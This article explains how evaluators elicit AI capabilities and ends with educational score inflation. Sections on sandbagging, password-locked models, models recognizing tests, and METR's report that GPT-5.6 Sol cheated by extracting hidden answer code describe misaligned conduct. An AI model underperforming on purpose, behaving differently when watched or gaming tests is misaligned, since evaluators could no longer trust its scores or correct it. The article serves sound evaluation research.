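| Tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |

These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. Each gain also applies only to particular tests. For example, a calculator doesn't improve a model's translations, whereas 20 times as much training computation probably would.

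### Repeated attempts

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. A tester could estimate it by making $k$ attempts and looking for a success, but the result would be very noisy. The usual method is to make a larger number of attempts, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and work out what share of all possible selections of $k$ attempts would include a correct one:

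$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. Suppose 3 of 20 attempts are correct. For a single attempt, the formula gives $1 - 17/20 = 15\%$. For five attempts, there are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20, and 6,188 ways to choose five of the 17 failures, so the estimate is $1 - 6188/15504 = 60\%$. The shortcut $1 - 0.85^5$ gives 56%, and its estimates are too low on average.

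The higher success rate from five attempts matters when someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A programmer with good tests can run five attempts and keep the program that passes, and an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. Without such a check, the user can only pick one of the five answers at random, which still succeeds only 15% of the time.

Pass@k also rewards guessing. On questions with four options, a model that answers at random has a pass@5 of 76%, since $1 - 0.75^5 = 0.76$. Guessing also helps on maths problems with short answers, though less. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On AIME 2024, a much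 harder competition exam, they found one for five of the six problems they could judge.

### Larger budgets of tokens and time

A tester can also let a single attempt run longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual token limits to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The team, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual budgets. When an attempt grew long, the model replaced its earlier steps with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other it received only an acknowledgement.

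Letting the model submit more than once helped on every benchmark. Telling it whether an answer was correct helped most on SWE-bench Pro and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. But this feedback gives the model a perfect checker, so the scores are weak evidence of what a user without one would get.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%. The effect was larger on its cybersecurity tasks, for which AISI estimates a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task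 takes a person 12 hours, according to AISI.

Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. The cap also affects estimates of progress. Among models from the past year, the horizon rose about 60% more steeply at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra budget.

A single run with a large token budget is still affordable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks could be solved only with more than 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the one before. A full evaluation costs more than a single run because it needs many tasks and several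 runs of each.

A larger budget does not always help. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on Cybench, a set of security challenges. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did find gains on Cybench, but no consistent gains on BOTS v1, a test of investigating attacks from security logs. On BOTS v1, agents often spent the extra money on more searches after already missing the crucial clue.

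Evaluators can learn more from a curve of scores against token budget than from one score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has levelled off, more tokens would probably not help in the same harness, although adding a missing tool might.

### Tools and the harness

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that includes small programs with memory faults. A model received a program's source code and had to reply with one input string that would exploit the fault. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or use a debugger. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on the buffer-overflow tests, in which an overlong input spills into neighbouring memory. Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

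Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, repeated the tests with a harness called Naptime. It gave the model a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter, a debugger and up to 16 steps, and it checked proposed solutions automatically. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose to 1.00. Critics of company evaluations later cited this as a rise from 5% to 100%, but it took both the harness and repeated attempts:

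| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the harness made far more difference than the extra attempts. With the original prompt, even 20 attempts produced only partial solutions.

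Naptime's prompt, like Meta's, did not mention that the model had to exploit a memory fault. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's best score rose from 0.26 to 0.72. A harness that brings out one model's best performance may therefore leave a large elicitation gap for another.

Better elicitation can also expose faults in a test. On a second group of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts, but many of the programs were easy to crash in a way their creators had not intended. When Glazunov and Brand fixed this flaw, the score fell to 0.55. GPT-4 Turbo also got a perfect score on the buffer-overflow tests, but that did not make it a dangerous hacker. Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work.

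### Fine-tuning and the line between eliciting and teaching

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it can add an ability as well as draw one out. The distinction matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to unlock a hidden ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*). Testing a model before fine-tuning can't distinguish the two cases, because the model may score zero whether or not it has the hidden ability.

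If a model needs only a few examples to do a task, that is a useful sign that it could already do it. If somebody asks "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably answer "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one worked example may be enough to indicate which kind of answer the user wants. If a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules and an example fits only one of them, that example removes $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits of uncertainty about the rule. This works only if the right rule is already among those the model could apply.

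Teaching many separate things takes longer. Suppose that a task requires 100 unrelated concepts and that each training example illustrates one of them at random. A model that knew none of them would need about 519 examples, on average, to meet every concept once. Donoway and colleagues propose to measure how much a model absorbs along the way:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right]$$

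Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on the $i$-th example just before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. In their toy models, teaching shows up as a phase in which additional examples become more valuable as the model gets close to meeting every concept. The measure can mislead if the early examples mainly teach the answer format, so they recommend scoring only the answer. These results are theoretical, and the toy models are much simpler than real fine-tuning.

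A second way to tell elicitation from teaching is to check whether the examples contain the content of the answers. By this test, the practice Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models for MMLU was mostly elicitation, while the maths practice they gave for GSM8K was at least partly teaching.

The third sign is whether a weaker model gains as much. If it does, the examples or tools probably supplied the ability. In the buffer-overflow tests, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score by 69 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by only 3, so the debugger alone did not produce the gain. But a weaker model may fail to gain simply because it can't use the tools or has misunderstood the task, as Gemini 1.5 Flash seems to have done. It may also be slower to learn from examples, so the examples could have taught the stronger model the ability even if only that model gained.

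The kind of training alone doesn't show whether a model gained a new capability or had an existing one drawn out. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning may only amplify behaviour it already has.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

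Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. The model gets feedback on whether each attempt was right, but it never sees a correct solution that it didn't write itself. This suggests that the training elicits abilities the model already had. But the model makes a great many attempts during training, so it could also discover something new.

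Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods make existing abilities more reliable but do not add new ones.

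An invented example shows how the curves can cross. A base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it solves 60 of them 90% of the time and the other 40 only 0.1% of the time. Training raises pass@1 from 10% to 54%, but the base model is ahead from nine attempts onwards. At 128 attempts, the base model solves practically all the problems and the trained one about 65%. The trained model can still solve the other 40, but it would need far more attempts.

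Crossing curves are weak evidence that an ability has disappeared. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a crossing is real, and interprets crossings as a change in which problems the model solves easily rather than proof that the base model sets a ceiling.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why training may neglect the hardest problems. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each reward with the group's average:

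$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative $\hat{A}_i$ less likely. If every attempt fails, every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all eight of eight attempts 92% of the time.

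ProRL, the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues, argues that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve if the training is long enough and carefully controlled. Another reply, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, which lets it complete longer chains of reasoning than it could before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90% per step, it will solve the problem about 12% of the time. The model could already do every step before training, but 256 attempts would almost certainly have produced no solution, so in practice the training has given it a new ability.

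Experiments on combining skills give mixed support to this argument. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and with solution structures they had not practised. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained pairs of maths problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs averaged 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% after training on single problems. A 30-billion-parameter model gained less, averaging 78% compared with 58%. By the third sign, the smaller model's larger gain suggests that the training supplied something, although that model also had more room to improve. Because these are average scores, they don't establish that the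 models can solve chains they previously couldn't.

*OMEGA* (2025), a study of maths skills, found less transfer. Reinforcement learning improved individual skills, but training a model separately on greatest common divisors and polynomial roots did not help it solve problems that combined the two. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models and three maths benchmarks, pass@256 ended up 9.8 points above the base models, compared with 0.5 points below for reinforcement learning alone. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises a model's score by more than 3 points.

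The evidence is mixed on whether the sixty solutions elicited ability the model already had or taught it something new. Sixty is very few, which suggests elicitation, but the solutions contained worked mathematics from a stronger model, which suggests teaching. They were also meant to demonstrate general habits, such as checking one's work and trying several approaches. If the model mainly picked up those habits, it may already have had most of the maths it needed. Training another copy on solutions that demonstrate the same habits in an unrelated subject would help separate the two explanations.

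The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion for fairly short training runs on small and medium-sized models, but it doesn't establish a general limit on reinforcement learning. They themselves suggest that longer training and practice in interactive environments might produce new abilities, and developers now use both.

A buyer may not care whether training created an ability or made an existing one reliable. For a safety evaluator, a base model's rare successes at a dangerous task are a warning, because reinforcement learning can make them frequent. Zero successes in 256 attempts is only modestly reassuring, because the true success rate could still be about 1%, and giving the model a few dozen worked solutions might be enough to change the result.

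## How far elicitation can be trusted

When testers can no longer raise a model's score, they cannot tell whether they have reached the model's limit or only the limit of their methods. Nobody knows the true limit of a commercial model, so testers cannot check an elicitation method against it. Researchers instead test the methods on models in which they have hidden a known ability.

They do this largely out of concern about *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A developer could train a model to do badly on safety tests. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. A model might also sandbag without being trained to, if it recognized a safety test and doing badly served a goal it had acquired.

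### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

In the usual design, researchers train a capable model to withhold an ability but keep a password that restores it. With the password they measure the full score, $F$, and without it the withheld score, $W$. Testers then try to recover the ability without using the password. If they reach a score of $E$, their method has recovered a share

$$r = \frac{E - W}{F - W}$$

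of the gap. For example, if the model scores 20% without the password and 80% with it, a method that gets it to 65% has recovered 45 of the 60 points, or 75%.

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the design with models of about 7 billion parameters. When the task required a long answer, such as a program or a mathematical solution, fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the ability. Recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains little information. Fine-tuning on examples from one subject usually restored the ability in other subjects too.

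The method depended on good examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, the score often stayed far below the model's full score, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which relied on examples from an earlier version of the model. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the model's visible attempts were so poor that there was little success to reward. This limitation is serious because nobody can write the examples the method needs when a model is better than any human expert at a task.

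In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning, prompting and *steering* on models like these and on a new kind built to resist elicitation. Steering alters a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. On multiple-choice tests, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of model, but steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the resistant kind. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it, and found signs that combining methods helps.

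### Reference-grafting

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that steering failed because of how testers had done it. They recorded a model's activations when it answered honestly and when it withheld, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, $v$, scaled to length 1. Earlier steering had pushed the activations along such a direction by a fixed amount. Reference-grafting sets them to the position they have in honest answers, $t^{*}$:

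$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^{*} v$$

The second term removes the activation $h$'s component along $v$, and the third adds the honest value. In one small model, the withholding state was at −28 along this direction and the honest state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. A smaller change, such as setting the value to zero, would not have been enough.

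The researchers tried this on science questions with eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Grafting recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103%. (A figure above 100% means the treated model slightly outscored the one with the password.) Grafting didn't change the models' parameters or need correct answers.

The method needs access to the model's activations, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. It also needs examples of the model answering honestly. Two to five pairs of honest and withheld answers were enough, but Le and colleagues obtained the honest ones with the password, which a real tester would not have. In a test on hazardous knowledge, honest examples from harmless science questions recovered about 90% of the gap. Without the password, recovery fell to about 28%.

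The honest examples must also come from a model that withholds in the same way as the model being tested. A direction taken from models instructed to answer wrongly recovered almost nothing in models trained to answer wrongly.

Even with the password, some elicitation attempts failed. Grafting recovered only 44% of the gap in one model from *The Elicitation Game*, and 39% in a general-purpose model that withheld its programming ability. On a rebuilt version of the resistant model, grafting slightly lowered the score, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. On an original resistant model, grafting seemed to recover 89% when the researchers scored only the letter of the chosen answer. But much of the model's text was incoherent, and the figure was 35% when they required coherent answers. Fine-tuning is therefore the best-supported method, but its success on ordinary password-locked models does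 not guarantee success on others.

Detecting that a model is withholding a capability is harder than recovering that capability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind exercise, led by AISI, in which testers at first classified only one of five models correctly and raised false alarms on all three honest ones. They classified two of the five correctly once they could also train the models.

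### Models trained to withhold as stand-ins

All these models underperform because researchers trained or instructed them to. The overview in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) shows that password-locked models remain a common testbed, so much of the evidence depends on how well they represent a model that sandbags on its own.

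Greenblatt and colleagues list several ways in which a model trained to hide an ability may differ from one that sandbags naturally. The trained model can follow one simple rule about when to withhold the ability, while a natural sandbagger might respond to its circumstances in much more complicated ways. The trained model's poor answers imitate a weaker model's real attempts, so some are correct and reinforcement learning can reward them, whereas a natural sandbagger might never try a promising approach. The researchers had also given the trained model extra practice at the ability before training the model to hide it, which may have made that ability unusually easy to elicit.

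Some experiments have come closer to sandbagging that arises naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models to withhold an ability from the start, and needed two to four times as many examples to recover it as when they added the withholding at the end. Le and colleagues rewarded models for wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested a test. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap when these models picked an answer from a list, but it failed in three of four runs when a model learned to withhold while writing freely. It is unknown whether grafting would work on sandbagging that nobody trained.

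Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives a theoretical reason to expect elicitation to work on natural sandbaggers. If a model does badly because it reasons that it is being tested and should look weak, dropping that reasoning during fine-tuning would immediately improve its results. The change is also simple, much like no longer refusing requests, so fine-tuning should need few examples to produce it, however the habit arose. But a model that sandbagged only on a few crucial tasks might never do so during fine-tuning, which would then have nothing to correct. Taylor and colleagues add that a natural sandbagger might adapt to resist elicitation, or might be easier to catch because it reveals its plan in its written reasoning.

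These experiments are better at showing that a method is weak than that it is good. If a method cannot recover an ability that researchers know a model has, testers have little reason to trust it on an unfamiliar model. Success shows only that the method works against the kinds of withholding that someone has thought to build. The experiments also cannot cover abilities that nobody has observed, because researchers need to measure the model's full score first.

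### Bounding people and bounding the model

A test score gives only a minimum, but a safety evaluator needs a maximum, and Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds.

Elicitation can put a bound on what people could get out of a model by writing better prompts, building tools or training it further. Testers can establish this bound if they are better at elicitation than the people they are worried about. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, so what the contractors cannot achieve, the terrorists probably can't either. The contractors have less labour and skill than all the programmers who work on open models, but they can read what those programmers publish. If the developer repeats the tests as new methods appear, the bound can stay up to date. This works only while the developer controls the model, because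 nobody can withdraw it once its parameters are public, even if a later test reveals a danger.

The other bound is on what the model itself might do when deployment differs from the test. Suppose a model writes sound code for its testers but inserts hidden weaknesses when it meets cues that occur only in real use. Users don't have to elicit this behaviour, so comparing their skill with the testers' does not help. Redwood Research's argument for this bound holds only if a model that would hold back on the test also holds back during the fine-tuning meant to elicit its ability, the fine-tuning penalizes holding back, and the penalty removes the behaviour.

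The first step can fail even with a fair split of the tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, fine-tunes the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task, such as colluding with other copies of itself, that task has an even chance of ending up in the test half. If it does, the fine-tuning never penalizes holding back on it, and a low score doesn't show that the model is incapable of the task. Training on all ten would avoid this problem, but it might teach the model something it couldn't do before.

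### Models that recognize evaluations

The second bound is harder to establish if the model can distinguish a test from real use. *System cards*, the safety reports developers publish with new models, suggest that current models often can.

In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often remarked that the scenarios were tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, reports significantly more such remarks than in earlier models. Counting remarks misses silent recognition, though, and Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from deployment without saying so (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of test recognition than in GPT-6 Astra (thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). *Chinese AI models are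 learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings by Neo Research for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, a judge model concluded that Mythos had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the model's card gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

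OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour at comparable moments in real use. For a test of whether a programming agent heeds warnings, Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models said they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Yet they behaved worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

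The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. In a follow-up experiment, telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their scores substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the size of the gap between them is less certain than the effect of stating a purpose.

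An informal test found a change in the more worrying direction, towards better behaviour when a model is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 (the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, according to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*) took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The Fable 5.2 result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that merely mentioning a test has no effect, but the added line also revealed what the benchmark measured. The test was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

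None of this shows that a model has hidden an ability. The experiments studied behaviour, and recognizing a test is only one of the things a model would need to do to sandbag. Anthropic judged the effects on behaviour to be modest in Claude Opus 4.8. But the second bound depends on test results carrying over to deployment, and if a model can tell the two apart, evaluators have to estimate how much its behaviour differs between them. Comparing tests with real use, as OpenAI has started to do, works for common situations such as warnings in a programming job, but there is no record of real use to compare with for rare and catastrophic acts.

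### How the scoring rule changes the result

Even when testers agree on how hard to try, they can disagree on what counts as success. The clearest example concerns METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR gives the model more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and fits a curve of the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

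where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 8 hours and $\beta = 1$, for example, a model would solve 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour ones.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

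| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, even though both come from the same runs of the same model. For comparison, AISI's estimate of the horizon on its cybersecurity tasks rose about sevenfold when it allowed 20 times as many tokens. The two organizations use different tasks and success rates, but the choice of scoring rule can matter as much as a large increase in the token budget.

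Each way of counting cheating runs has a drawback. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, when it may have been able to. Counting them as successes gives credit for finding loopholes, which is a real skill but not the one METR set out to measure. It also puts the time horizon far beyond the longest task, so the figure is extrapolated from the curve. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and it overstates the model's ability if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve honestly.

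METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not significantly beyond its best rivals. That fits the lowest estimate, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a tester who changed only the instructions might get a different horizon.

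Newer models vary enormously in how often they game the scoring. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports tests by the startup Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A low rate makes a horizon easier to interpret, provided the model behaves the same way elsewhere. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's artificial environments, but it exploited a flaw in a task from an ordinary programming benchmark.

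### What a negative result supports

Suppose a developer has decided not to release a model that could solve 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. The model scores 20%, and after the best available fine-tuning it scores 38%. If the fine-tuning recovered a share $r$ of whatever the model was withholding, the full score is

$$F = W + \frac{E - W}{r}$$

With $r = 90\%$, this gives $20 + 18/0.9 = 40\%$, which is below the limit. With $r = 39\%$, the worst programming result for grafting, it gives 66%. The model stays under the limit if the fine-tuning recovered more than 60% of the gap. The main evidence on whether it did comes from experiments on models with known abilities. If the score had not risen, the formula would not help, because the model might have had nothing to withhold or the method might have recovered none of what it withheld.

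The developer therefore can't conclude that the model is unable to do the tasks. It can report that the score stayed at or below 38% with the prompts, tools, training examples, number of tokens and attempts, and rule for cheating that it used, and that the limit allows for a method that missed up to 40% of the hidden ability. If the claim is about how the model will behave in deployment, the developer also has to explain why it thinks the model would not act differently there.

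## How educational tests separate coaching from readiness to learn

When a district's maths results go up, its pupils may know more maths, or their teachers may have coached them on the questions they expected. Education researchers call a rise that exceeds the real gain in learning *score inflation*, and they look for it by giving pupils a different test. Two pupils who fail the same problem may also need different amounts of teaching, since one might solve it after a short explanation and the other only after weeks of lessons. Some researchers include the explanation in the test to tell such pupils apart.

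### A district that changed its test

In the 1980s, many American states and school districts began to judge schools and teachers by their pupils' test results. By 1988 John Cannell, a physician, had noticed that almost every state reported scores above the national average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. It was possible because publishers calculated the "national average" from a sample of pupils who had taken the test some years earlier. Every state can beat an old average if pupils have improved since then, or if teachers have got to know the test.

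Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, could separate these explanations because the large, poor urban district they studied had changed its test. Its third graders (aged eight or nine) took one commercial multiple-choice test until the spring of 1986 and a different one of the same general kind from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

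The district reported its results as grade equivalents. The median American third grader scores 3.7 in the spring, and each additional 0.1 represents about one more month of school.

| Year | Maths test | Score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, last year of official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

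Official results dropped sharply in 1987, partly because the new test's national average was more recent and more demanding. They then recovered by the equivalent of six months of maths learning. If the pupils of 1990 had learned that much more, they should also have done well on the old test, but they scored four months lower on it than the pupils of 1986. The most likely explanation is that teachers had prepared the pupils of 1986 for the old test and those of 1990 for the new one, so the pupils of 1990 may have known as much maths as their predecessors.

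The reasoning behind such an audit is a subtraction. Suppose that pupils' command of a subject improves by $g$, and that preparation which helps only on the official test adds a further $s$ to their scores there. On a second test, for which nobody has prepared them, they improve only by $g$, so

$$\Delta_{\text{official}} - \Delta_{\text{audit}} = (g + s) - g = s$$

This works only if both tests cover the same subject matter, pupils try equally hard on both, and the two scales are comparable. Koretz and colleagues checked each condition as far as they could.

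Converting the 1990 results on the old test to a more recent national average, to make the scales comparable, lowered the median school to 3.7, six months below its official result. Pupils who took both tests showed a similar difference. Their median maths score was at the 67th percentile nationally on the official test and the 51st on the old one.

A bigger worry was that pupils might not try hard on the researchers' tests, which had no consequences for anyone. So the researchers gave some pupils a parallel form of the official test, with different questions written to the same design, a few weeks after the real one. The median maths score was 4.8, compared with 4.9 on the official form. Pupils had evidently not stopped trying, although practice from the official test may have made up for some lost effort. The result also suggests that teachers had not simply drilled the actual questions.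 The gain carried over to new questions of the same design but not to another test of the same subject. AI researchers look for this pattern with control benchmarks.

The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as the official one but included open-ended questions. Because such questions are harder for everybody, they set the scale by giving both tests in two other districts, where the official test was not used under pressure. After this adjustment, pupils still scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading than on the official test.

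A change in the district's population cannot explain the overall decline on the old test, because minority enrolment in the median school had changed by less than two percentage points. It could have produced some of the same results, since schools where minority enrolment had grown tended to have larger declines.

The reading results were less consistent. On the old test, the median school's score fell by about four months between 1986 and 1990, as it had in maths, yet in 1990 pupils did about as well on the old test as on the new one. Official reading scores had never recovered from the change of test, rising only one month in three years. There may be little inflation to detect when official scores have barely risen.

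*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, argues that the evidence for score inflation is thin and relies heavily on an experiment in an unidentified district with unidentified tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised the district confidentiality, and another district withdrew weeks before the testing because of the political risk of being named. They had good reasons for the secrecy, but it prevents anyone else from checking the data against the district's own records.

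### State results and the national test

Later audits named the places they studied. Many used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils across the country. NAEP reports no results for individual pupils or ordinary schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. Linn, Graue and Sanders had already used it in 1990 to argue that the gains states reported in the late 1980s were partly spurious.

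One of the largest discrepancies was in Kentucky. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) found that fourth-grade reading scores on the state's test had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while the state's NAEP scores had not risen. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that gains on the Texas test were several times as large as the state's gains on NAEP. The gap between white and minority pupils also narrowed on the Texas test but not on NAEP.

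A state test can also serve as the second test, in place of NAEP. Chicago was the first large urban district to introduce a comprehensive accountability system, and Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* summarizes the economist Brian Jacob's research on whether its rising scores were real. Scores rose sharply on the test that carried consequences, but Jacob found that younger pupils made no matching improvement on a state test that carried none for them.

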